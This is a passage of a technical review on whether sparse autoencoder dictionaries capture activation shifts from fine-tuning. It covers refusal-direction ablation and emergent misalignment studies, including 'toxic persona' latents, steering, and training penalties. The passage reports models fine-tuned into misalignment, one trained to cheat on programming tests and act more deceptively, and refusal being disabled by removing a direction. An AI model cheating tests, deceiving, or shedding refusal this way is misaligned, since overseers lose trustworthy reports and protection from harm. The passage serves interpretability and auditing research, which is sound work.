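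Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their main experiment, they trained 96 SAEs on the same data in the same order, with different random starting weights. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a decoder vector whose cosine similarity with its own was at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% did. They repeated this for several types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents. For ReLU SAEs, the type that Prasanth K trained on the shifts, 76% to 81% of latents were stable and less than 1% were unstable. JumpReLU SAEs had 60% to 62% stable latents, and TopK SAEs had 50% to 62%.

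By contrast, only 0.01% to 0.02% of Prasanth K's latents, or about two or three per SAE, had a cosine above 0.7 with any Gemma Scope vector. Ordinary variation between seeds is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. But Gerasimov and colleagues trained each SAE on a billion activations, so undertraining of Prasanth K's SAEs could still explain it. The most useful control would be an SAE trained on the original model's activations with Prasanth K's settings and the same small amount of data. If its latents matched Gemma Scope well, the poor match of the δ-trained SAEs would be evidence about the shifts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should routinely report how well an SAE's features reappear between runs.

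Gerasimov and colleagues also found that a dictionary can contain a direction without any single vector matching it. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across runs, but as a group they spanned much the same subspace each time. To see how this could happen, they built artificial activations in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. Different SAEs recovered the plane but represented it with different vectors, so most of those 20 features had no consistent match.

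### Testing a write direction directly

A rank-one adapter that writes to the stream has its write direction $b$ in its weights, so one can compare $b$ directly with every decoder vector at that layer without training a second SAE. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 rescale each attention and MLP output before adding it to the stream, so for these models the comparison should use the rescaled direction. Because the adapter's scalar can be negative, the comparison should ignore the sign of the cosine. With a dictionary the size of Prasanth K's, the best match for a random direction would have a median absolute cosine of about 0.068, and only 1% of random directions would have a best match above about 0.083.

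A match can be far above chance and still account for little of $b$. If the best match has a cosine of 0.1, that dictionary vector accounts for only 1% of $b$'s squared length. However, a dictionary can represent $b$ well even when its cosine with each vector is low. If $b$ is an equal mixture of 12 orthogonal dictionary vectors, its cosine with each is only 0.29. Prasanth K would class it as weakly aligned, although the 12 vectors together reconstruct it exactly.

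A better measure is therefore how much of $b$ a few dictionary vectors can rebuild. For comparison, the best 12 vectors from a random dictionary of this size would rebuild only about 4% of it. A good result would show that the dictionary could represent $b$, but the captured share would still be needed to show whether the encoder does so on real text.

No published study appears to have compared a rank-one adapter's write direction with an SAE's decoder vectors. The adapters from Wang and colleagues would be good candidates for this comparison, because each modifies a single layer and adds vectors that lie almost along one line.

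Prasanth K's adapters can't substitute for this experiment. The lowest rank was 4, and the parameter counts imply that all 42 of the model's layers had adapters. Even at rank 4, the adapters on the attention output matrices alone could have written about 150 different directions by layer 38. Later layers would have spread the shift further.

If Gemma Scope did miss part of the shifts, the study also can't connect that gap in the dictionary to behaviour. Prasanth K reports that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts, even though training had roughly halved the loss.

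Dictionaries may still lack some of the directions adapters write, particularly ones the original model seldom uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK SAEs recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in a real model, so the percentages may not hold for real models. But if real SAEs also recover mostly common features, a dictionary is more likely to contain an adapter's direction when the adapter strengthens something common in ordinary text than something rare.

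## How well do sparse autoencoders rebuild directions known to control behaviour?

The best-studied case is the direction that makes chat models refuse harmful requests. A combination of 64 dictionary vectors from a sparse autoencoder reproduces only about a quarter of this direction's squared length, yet removing that combination from the model's activations disables refusal about as well as removing the direction itself. Latents that capture only a small share of a shift's squared length may therefore still capture the part that changes behaviour.

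### The refusal direction

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal. Removing it stops a chat model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, at the last token before the answer.

Galichin and colleagues tested whether an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B could rebuild the refusal direction at layer 15 of the chat version. The SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active on each token. They ranked the latents by how much more strongly they fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, and took the top few. They then found the non-negative combination of those latents' dictionary vectors that came closest to the refusal direction. They did this twice, ranking the latents once on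 the chat model and once on the base model.

| Number of latents | Cosine, latents chosen on the chat model | Share of squared length | Cosine, latents chosen on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 9% | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 19% | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 26% | 0.34 |

Only five latents appeared in both sets of 64, so the chat model uses mostly different latents to respond to harmful requests.

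A cosine of 0.51 is well above the 0.12 or so that 64 random vectors would reach in the stream's 2,304 dimensions, so the chosen latents clearly have something to do with refusal. But with 65,536 vectors to choose from, picking the 64 best aligned with the refusal direction could give about 0.5 even if the dictionary were random. Galichin and colleagues' result is more meaningful because they chose latents by when they fired, not by their direction.

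The figure also probably understates what the SAE captures. The refusal direction is a difference between two averages, so it includes latents that fire less on harmful instructions and small changes in many latents outside the top 64. The test left out both. Some of the missing 74% may therefore be in the latents rather than the reconstruction error.

Galichin and colleagues gave the chat model 100 harmful prompts and removed the component along the rebuilt direction at every layer and token. The share of answers that a classifier judged safe fell from 1.0 to about 0.1, much the same as when they removed the true direction. Removing the version built from the base model's latents lowered the share only to about 0.7. Adding the version built from the chat model's latents at layer 15 made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests, while adding the base version had almost no effect.

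If the model writes its refusal signal exactly along the true direction, removing the component along a vector with a cosine of 0.51 weakens the signal by only 26%, so it is surprising that the removal has such a large effect. The true direction may contain more than refusal, such as differences in topic between the two sets of instructions, and the 64 latents may capture the part that later layers use. Refusal may also have a threshold, so that a 26% reduction is enough. Or the removal could have stopped early layers from detecting that the request was harmful.

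As a control to help separate these explanations, researchers could remove a vector that has the same cosine with the true direction but is otherwise random. If the model still refused, the dictionary vectors would have to contain something more specific than a quarter of the direction.

The result is encouraging for auditors, but Galichin and colleagues found the right latents by comparing harmful and harmless instructions, which they could do because they already knew which behaviour they were looking for. An auditor who doesn't know what a fine-tune changed has no such comparison to start from.

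### How much carries over from base to chat models

Galichin and colleagues also tested base SAEs more generally, at three depths in each of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching the text from web pages to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The base SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the amount of conversation in the models' pretraining data.

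The activations themselves often changed considerably. When both models were given the same web text, the cosine between their activations was below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. At that cosine, the shift is at least 44% of the activation's length. On these tokens, the overlap of 0.1 to 0.5 between the active latents means a turnover of 0.5 to 0.9. Mei and Ma found turnover in this range when they added an irrelevant sentence to a prompt. Galichin and colleagues selected tokens with large shifts, so average turnover across all tokens was presumably lower.

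They use the term "feature drift" for this pattern, in which fine-tuning makes existing features fire in new contexts instead of creating new features. The "misaligned persona" latents that strengthen in emergent misalignment would be another example. As further evidence, they report that the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. Its squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations.

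But this ratio does not determine the captured share. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 and the SAE's errors on the two activations, $e$ and $e'$, are equally long. If $\rho$ is the cosine between them, then

$$C = 1 - \frac{\lVert e' - e\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2} = 1 - 2(0.5)(1-\rho) = \rho.$$

The captured share is 0.8 if the two errors have a cosine of 0.8, but zero if they are unrelated. Because the active latents differ so much on these tokens, the errors may differ a lot too. Galichin and colleagues collected both models' activations on the same tokens, so they could calculate the captured share directly.

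### The same model, different training text

An SAE can fail to represent a direction compactly even when the model already uses it. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 interim report, examined the refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. SAEs trained on the model's activations on general web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable latents. The latent most related to refusal was too coarse and steered the model less well than the direction itself.

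An SAE trained on chat data rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on web text, and its refusal latents were better for steering. Both SAEs used the same chat model, so the difference came from the training text. The SAE trained on web text either lacked the refusal concept or spread it over many latents.

A low captured share after fine-tuning might therefore have little to do with the fine-tuning. Suppose an adapter changes how a model gives medical advice. An SAE trained on web text may have reconstructed medical conversations poorly even in the original model, so the baseline for captured share should come from text in the same domain.

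### Lessons from steering vectors

Researchers have also tried to use SAEs to rebuild steering vectors for behaviours other than refusal, and Mayne and colleagues describe mixed results from these earlier attempts. In GPT-2 XL, some of the latents an SAE assigned to a steering vector had no obvious connection to the behaviour, and removing them sometimes improved steering. In another study, rebuilt vectors did much worse than the originals at tasks such as making a model translate from English to Spanish.

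Mayne and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that a steering vector lacks the component that all activations share, which makes it unlike the inputs the SAE learned to encode. Without that component, the encoder's constants, such as 86.2 for one latent, can switch latents on by themselves.

This problem mostly does not apply to adapters, because a frozen SAE normally encodes the fine-tuned model's whole activation, which still contains the shared component. It arises only if someone encodes the shift or the write direction by itself, as in Prasanth K's test of Gemma Scope.

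The second problem is that latents can't be negative, so they can't represent the meaningful decreases in steering vectors. Adapters have a weaker form of this problem. If an adapter writes in the opposite direction to an active latent's dictionary vector, the latent's value can fall, but only to zero. In the SAEs from Galichin and colleagues, more than 99.8% of latents are already at zero on any given token. If a latent is active on 1% of tokens, for example, it can register such a change on at most that 1%. On the remaining tokens, the change either goes into the reconstruction error or raises another latent whose vector points the opposite way.

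Better ways of choosing coefficients for the existing dictionary vectors can avoid the first problem, but they don't automatically solve the second. A good match between a direction and a dictionary vector also doesn't guarantee that the corresponding latent will fire. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a test on artificial data in which 22 features each had a dictionary vector with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In a well-trained SAE, two of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded SAE.

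### Why training neglects weak and rare directions

An SAE's training objective gives it little reason to learn a direction that is weak or rare in the original model. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length $a$ to the activation on a fraction $p$ of tokens, at right angles to everything else. If no latent represents it, it adds $pa^2$ to the average squared error. A latent for this feature would remove that error, but in a JumpReLU SAE with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, it would also cost $\lambda p$. The net benefit is

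$$p\,(a^2 - \lambda).$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 4. A feature of length 10 that appears on 1% of tokens has a net benefit of 0.96. If it appears on only one token in a million, the benefit is 10,000 times smaller, so when there are too few latents for every feature, more common features will probably be represented instead. A feature of length 1 has a negative benefit however common it is, so the loss is lower if the feature is left in the reconstruction error. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but it keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations, so a weak feature can still be left out when stronger ones are present.

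This formula does not include the feature's effect on the model's output. If the original model never uses a direction, $p$ is zero and giving that direction a latent would not reduce the training loss, however strongly an adapter later writes along it.

*Domain specific SAEs* quotes an estimate from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a dictionary needs roughly a billion working latents to cover a concept seen once in a billion tokens.

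Real features also overlap and occur together, which complicates the simple formula. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), an optimal dictionary can stably leave out a feature that varies widely while each of the dictionary's latents is off. But if "labrador" appears only when "dog" does, a dictionary with a "dog" latent has to mix some of the labrador direction into that latent. The paper's clearest examples of missing structure in a real SAE came from applying an SAE trained on web text to code, where its latents for whitespace and formatting were inadequate.

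Even a common feature may not get its own vector. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used artificial data with known features and allowed only five active latents, too few to represent the data fully. An SAE with the correct features had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE that mixed correlated features reached 2.73, so the wrong dictionary scored better on the training objective. An adapter that strengthened one of the mixed features would change a latent that represents several.

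*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that training SAEs on squared error can misallocate their capacity. It compared standard SAEs with ones trained to preserve GPT-2 small's output. For activations entering layer 10, a standard SAE had 593 latents in a cluster whose vectors pointed away from the direction of greatest variance, while an SAE trained on outputs and later activations had two.

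That direction mattered very little. Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component along it with a value from another text, on every token except the first. This changed the model's predictions less than doing the same for any of the other 29 leading directions. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs trained on outputs also caused less than 45% of the loss increase that standard SAEs did.

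This kind of training might not solve the problem for adapters, because it favours directions that affect the original model's output on the training text. A direction that matters only on unusual prompts, or only after fine-tuning, could still have no latent.

A high overall score can hide how much an SAE neglects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance in activations but leave 33% of the variance outside a single dominant direction unexplained. If that direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

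$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}.$$

For this model, the ratio is about 890. Removing the dominant direction before SAE training and adding it back afterwards reduced the error outside that direction by about a third. This matters for studies of emergent misalignment, many of which use Qwen2.5 models.

### What the reconstruction error contains

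An SAE's error matters to an auditor because it is partly systematic, not just random noise. The error's size is even easier to predict than the error vector itself. Engels and colleagues could predict between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length with a linear function of the activation. Larger SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. According to the survey, the figures for the error vector are averages over the stream's coordinates, so they are not quite shares of the total squared error.

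The linearly predictable part of the error seems to contain more features that an SAE could still learn than the rest does. At a fixed number of active latents, wider SAEs had less predictable error, while the rest of the error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents were somewhat easier to interpret.

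*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared Gemma Scope with SAEs trained on clinical text. On Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope had a larger reconstruction error, and more of that error was linearly predictable. The general-purpose SAEs had evidently left out clinical directions that an SAE could represent.

Making the dictionary wider helps only up to a point. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the survey gives the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the unexplained share of variance, where $m$ is the number of latents:

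$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}.$$

By this formula, going from 16,384 latents to about a million lowers the unexplained share from 31% to 22%. No number of latents would bring it below 18.6%, though this limit is extrapolated and hasn't been proven.

One reason for such a limit may be that activations lie on curved surfaces, which a few straight directions can only approximate. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) studied 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found that reconstruction error varied sharply between layers. In their experiments with artificial surfaces, the number of dimensions determined how quickly error fell as dictionaries widened, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest width. SAEs might therefore capture quite different shares of the same adapter shift at different layers, so a test at one layer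 is not enough.

### Does the model use what the SAE leaves out?

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction makes a model worse at predicting text, but not all of this damage comes from lost information. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted Gemma Scope SAEs into Gemma 2 models and trained LoRA adapters on the later layers to restore the original predictions. The adapters removed 30% to 55% of the increase in loss caused by the SAEs. In Gemma 2 2B, adapting only the layer just after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers.

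The adapted layers received only the reconstruction, so they could not recover information the SAE had discarded. They must have learned to make better use of what was left, perhaps by inferring some of the missing part from it. The increase in loss therefore overstates how much information an SAE discards. The remaining 45% to 70% of the increase may reflect discarded information, but it could also reflect the short training, because the adapters were still improving when Chen and colleagues stopped after 15 million tokens.

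Other evidence suggests that models respond to what SAEs fail to reconstruct. As Engels and colleagues recount, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors increased a model's loss more than random vectors of the same length did. Later work found that this gap disappeared when the comparison used differences between real activations instead, so SAE errors seem to affect a model about as much as ordinary changes in its activations.

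Reconstruction errors also matter in studies that use SAEs to trace a model's computation. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, one such study's account of the model failed badly when it left out the errors in the residual stream. Another study used a related kind of dictionary that imitates the model's MLP layers. In its maps of the computation, 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, passed through error terms.

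Measuring average effects on text prediction can miss a small component that controls a particular behaviour. In an example described in the survey, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each token in the vocabulary that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They then separated out the part of various concept vectors that 16 of these directions could rebuild. This part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance.

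Replacing this small part with the corresponding part of another concept's vector put the other concept among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder did so in only 5%. The experiments used proprietary models, and the survey found no independent replication.

In the refusal experiment, a modest part of the direction also had most of the effect, and the dictionary contained that part. It is less clear whether an SAE would preserve the small component that drove the model's answers here. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of dictionary vectors lined up with their output-related directions, but they did not test whether an SAE's reconstruction keeps that component.

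## Do existing latents register emergent misalignment?

Existing latents do register emergent misalignment, at least in the fine-tunes that researchers have examined with SAEs. In GPT-4o, the change in a single latent separates misaligned fine-tunes from benign ones, even though the SAE learned that latent from the base model. Smaller open models have similar latents, which become more active after training with rank-32 adapters. These results are the best evidence against the dictionary claim. However, none of these studies used a rank-one adapter, and a latent can reliably become more active while most of the activation shift stays in the reconstruction error.

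### The toxic persona latent

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. (This is Miles Wang, not the Wang who studied out-of-context reasoning.) Their SAE has 2.1 million latents, 64 of which are active on each token. They trained it on pretraining text at the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, so its training included no activations from chat models or misaligned models. Drake and Eberstadt describe these runs as full fine-tuning, in which case they have no adapter rank.

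Wang and colleagues searched for relevant latents in two stages. They first ran the models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment and ranked the latents by how much their average value over all tokens rose after fine-tuning. They then added the decoder vector of each of the top 1,000 latents to the original model's activations, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. After retesting the best 40 at a range of strengths, they kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting the same vectors from the misaligned models' activations reduced misalignment.

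The latent with the tenth-largest rise was the most effective of the ten. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text it fires most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters, and in chats it fires on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

The average rise in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the training subjects. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because Wang and colleagues picked this latent for its average rise and its effect when steering, not for its ability to separate the models, and its meaning also fits the behaviour. With so many latents, some would separate the models by chance. With ten misaligned and ten aligned models, for example, a latent with random values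 would rank all the misaligned ones higher with a probability of 1 in 184,756, so about 11 of 2.1 million such latents would do so.

The latent's activation can also rise before any misalignment shows up in tests. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, it rose substantially with only 5% bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared only when that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o that they trained to cheat on programming tests, even though this model scored 0% on their main misalignment test and was more deceptive only on other tests.

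The toxic persona latent does not activate on everything a grader marks as misaligned. Some models trained on ordinary human-written answers gave a mixture of incoherent and misaligned responses, but the latent showed little activity. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different phenomenon, because the misalignment largely disappeared once they excluded the more incoherent models. The latent's activity can also fail to match behaviour after retraining. Retraining on good health advice almost completely realigned a model trained on insecure code, but the latent's activity did not fall all the way back to its original level.

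### An audit without the test prompts

An auditor usually doesn't have prompts known to bring out the problem, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data, 100 from each of nine datasets. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone who read the descriptions of the top 100 latents would have found all four. But two of the ten latents that best controlled misalignment were not in the top 1,000.

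This covers only the first stage of the search. The second stage, steering, still requires a way to measure the unwanted behaviour. Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was relatively easy because they already knew about the behaviour and a grader could detect it. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes inside the model.

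### Rank-32 adapters on open models

Vetter and colleagues applied a similar method to four open models, fine-tuned with rank-32 adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same subject (medicine, law or security), to exclude changes that any training on that subject would cause. Their SAEs had between 131,000 and 262,000 latents, far fewer than the one for GPT-4o.

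Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had no obvious connection to alignment, and many tracked conversation structure or particular tokens. But latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose in all four models, while latents for refusal, safety advice and the assistant's identity fell. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 latents per model by reading their descriptions and steered with each one.

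| Model | Latents steered | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 21.3% |

All rates in the table come from settings with at most 10% incoherent answers. (For Qwen, the paper's summary gives 24.6% for fine-tuning, which matches none of its results by subject.) Each rate is based on 240 answers, and the steering rates are probably a little too high because they are the best of many latents and strengths. The small difference for Llama therefore means little, but the 62.1% from steering Gemma 3 is well above any rate from fine-tuning. The Gemma 3 latent responds to attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" or uncensored character, much like the toxic persona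 latent in GPT-4o.

As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 latents per model, drawn at random from the 200 that had risen most. In the three models with published figures, these latents' best misalignment rates averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. So steering with an arbitrary latent almost never causes coherent misalignment, even if fine-tuning had strengthened that latent.

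The size of a latent's rise did not predict how well it worked for steering. An auditor who looks only at the largest changes could overlook the latents that work best for steering, even when the SAE registers them.

### Did fine-tuning use these latents?

Steering can show that a direction causes misalignment, but not that fine-tuning caused misalignment through that direction. When Vetter and colleagues added the vector for one of the Gemma 3 latents, which responds to arguments for lethal force, 12.5% of answers became misaligned. Yet this latent ranked only 4,063rd by increase in the medical model. In the security model it was lower than in the benign comparison, so that model is very unlikely to have become misaligned by strengthening it.

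Steering also moves activations much further than fine-tuning probably does. Chopra found that fine-tuning shifted activations in late layers of a small model by about 25% of their length. In Drake and Eberstadt's rank-one model, the shift had a cosine of 0.17 with a persona direction. If both figures held for one model, fine-tuning would move an activation along the persona direction by 0.25 × 0.17, or about 4% of its length. Wang and colleagues began their search at 40%, roughly nine times as far. The comparison is rough because these numbers come from different models.

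Subtracting a latent's vector from a misaligned model is a better test, because it can work only if the model's misbehaviour is sensitive to that direction. Subtracting the jailbreak-persona latent in Gemma 3 reduced misalignment from 35.0% to 5.4% in the medical model and from 27.1% to 6.3% in the security model, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% in the legal model. Subtracting the lethal-force latent left the rate above 21% in all three. The latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently realign those models.

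Even successful subtraction can remove more than fine-tuning added. A cleaner test would undo only the change that fine-tuning made to the latent on each token, replacing the fine-tuned activation $x'$ with

$$x' - \big(f_i(x') - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i.$$

This is a single-latent version of the splice test. If the misalignment disappeared, the change in that latent would be necessary for it. If the misalignment stayed, other latents or the uncoded part of the shift would be enough to sustain it.

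A rise in a latent is not enough to cause misalignment either. For each of 23 latents that cause misalignment when steered, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 web documents that most activated the latent. The target latent rose in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight its rise was among the 200 largest. But this training did not reliably produce coherent misalignment. The models often answered in the style of a web page, so the training may have disrupted the chat format before any persona could appear.

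### Latents that fall

Fine-tuning can also weaken latents that support good behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, uses the same 2-million-latent SAE but examines the 1,000 latents whose activations fell most in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The latent with the largest drop appears to represent the model's assistant persona. It is the most active of all the SAE's latents on the token that marks the start of an assistant's answer.

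Raising this latent brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. Other latents from the same group could also realign the models, but they made more answers incoherent. Lowering the latents in this group misaligned the original model only to a limited extent. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, in contrast to the persona latents that drive misalignment. Vetter and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama, where raising a latent for claims about the assistant's role reduced misalignment in the medical model from 22.9% to 1.7%.

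An SAE can register a decrease only in a latent that is already active. The assistant persona latent is a favourable case because it is strongly active at the start of an answer, where a large fall could influence everything the model writes next.

### Ranking latents by their effect

Ranking latents by activation change can miss important ones because it doesn't measure how strongly the model's output depends on each latent's direction. Dupre la Tour and Mossing address this with attribution, which estimates how much each direction contributed to a particular answer. They start with one misaligned model and a prompt that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly.

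Let $L$ be the negative log-probability of an answer, $\nabla_t L$ its gradient with respect to the activation $x_t$ on prompt token $t$, and $\bar{x}$ the average activation over many prompts. If $d_i$ has length 1, the attribution of latent $i$ is

$$A_{i,t} = -\big(\nabla_t L^\top d_i\big)\big((x_t-\bar{x})^\top d_i\big).$$

This score approximates how much $L$ would rise if the activation's component along $d_i$ were set to its average value. A large positive score means the component made the answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the score over the prompt's tokens and subtract the score for an aligned answer to the same prompt.

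The activations on the prompt are the same whichever answer follows, so only the gradients differ. The difference in attribution is therefore the average over tokens of

$$\big(g_t^\top d_i\big)\big((x_t-\bar{x})^\top d_i\big),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-odds of the misaligned answer over the aligned one. The first factor measures how much the choice between the answers depends on the direction, and the second measures how far the activation has moved along it.

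Suppose one component is 5 above its average but has a gradient of zero, while another is only 0.5 above its average but has a gradient of 0.4. The first contributes nothing to the log-odds and the second contributes 0.2, so attribution ranks the second higher, even though a ranking by size would put the first on top. Attribution can also identify a latent that fine-tuning did not change, if the later layers of the fine-tuned model now respond to it differently. This can easily happen when some adapters come after the SAE's layer.

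Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. The 100 latents with the highest attribution included more that could increase or reduce misalignment than the 100 with the largest activation changes, and had a larger average effect. They found the same in a second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs inappropriately. One latent, linked to outrage and provocative political writing, ranked first in both cases. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%.

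These results are weaker evidence about the sparse code than they may appear, because the attribution formula omits the encoder. The formula uses the activation's component along $d_i$, which can change while the latent stays below its threshold. Attribution could therefore give a high score to a latent that contributes nothing to the SAE's output.

This partly helps an auditor, because attribution can point to a useful direction that the encoder fails to detect. But with about two million dictionary vectors, many will overlap slightly with any direction, including one that the dictionary represents poorly. The scores of overlapping vectors also count some of the same effect more than once, so researchers can't use them to measure what share of the behaviour the dictionary explains. To measure how often the encoder fails, they could compare each high-scoring component with the corresponding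 latent's actual value on the same tokens.

### Blocking the latents during training

If fine-tuning needs certain latents to cause misalignment, preventing them from changing should prevent the misalignment. This avoids the main weakness of steering, because it tests what training can achieve without those latents. The penalty that Ustaomeroglu and Qu placed on 20 latents works this way. They used rank-16 adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and added this term to the usual training loss:

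$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\in K^+}\max\big(0,\,f_i(x')-f_i(x)\big)^2+\sum_{i\in K^-}\max\big(0,\,f_i(x)-f_i(x')\big)^2\Big].$$

The set $K^+$ contains latents that rise in misaligned models, and $K^-$ contains latents that fall. The penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, is zero unless a latent moves in the harmful direction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the latents using a model trained on bad financial advice.

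The same 20 latents also worked for other subjects. At one setting, the penalty reduced misalignment outside the narrow task by an average of 93% across six training datasets. The models still learned the narrow task, and were only about 4% less likely to give the bad advice that the training was meant to teach. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

The choice of latents mattered. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 with the largest changes reduced it only partly. Swapping some latents between $K^+$ and $K^-$ also made the method less effective. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of latents, misalignment dropped sharply once they blocked about 13. The three latents added just before this drop had little effect alone, so the behaviour seems to depend on a group of latents rather than one or two.

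The protection faded with longer training, even though the penalty stayed close to zero. After two passes through the data at a moderate setting, about 32% of answers were misaligned. An auditor who monitored only these 20 latents on the training data would have found almost no harmful change in a badly misaligned model.

This looks like the hypothesised failure, but there are other explanations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found in a second search that at least part of the new route ran through other latents in the dictionary. The 20 latents from that search had a little over half the average steering effect of the first set.

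The original 20 latents may also have changed on the misalignment test questions. The penalty covers only the answer tokens in the training data, which are bad financial advice, and the test uses other questions, so a near-zero penalty does not rule this out. Measuring the latents on the test questions would be easy and would show whether the misalignment really arose by another route.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu think it unlikely that the latents changed meaning, partly because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. But an SAE can reconstruct activations well overall and still miss a small shift.

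Drake and Eberstadt found that steering against a persona direction during training can increase misalignment. They fully fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from a persona direction found without an SAE. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, and it rose with all three random seeds. Steering along random directions did not raise it. They suggest that for openly harmful data, the persona is one part of a more distributed solution. If they switched the steering off for the test, a simpler explanation is possible. Training may have shifted the model towards the persona to offset the steering, and this shift remained once the steering stopped. The penalty on latents creates no such pressure, because it adds nothing to the activations.

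### How much of the shift do these latents capture?

A latent can be a reliable sign of misalignment and still capture very little of the activation shift. Suppose a latent rises by 0.05 on average, the change has a standard deviation of 0.3 across tokens, and each token's shift has length 5. Over 44 prompts of 100 tokens each, the standard error of the average is about 0.0045 if the tokens are independent. The rise is then 11 standard errors, which is easy to detect, although tokens in the same prompt are not independent, so detection would be harder in practice. But even if the latent reproduces its part of the shift exactly, it captures only about 0.4% of the squared length.

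Wang et al. and Vetter et al. report average changes in latents, not the share of the shift that the latents capture. Their results therefore rule out only the stronger version of the dictionary claim, that the SAE has no useful trace of the change. They are still compatible with the weaker version, that most of the shift is in the reconstruction error and a small but informative part is in the latents.

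The missing part could still affect behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt removed a misaligned model's own persona direction, its misalignment rate fell from 21% to 10%. The remaining misbehaviour could depend on other latents, on directions that the dictionary represents poorly, or on both.

The latent results are also compatible with very low turnover. If the toxic persona latent replaced one of the 64 active latents on a token, turnover would be only 3%. Even if all ten main misalignment latents switched on at once, turnover would be 27%.

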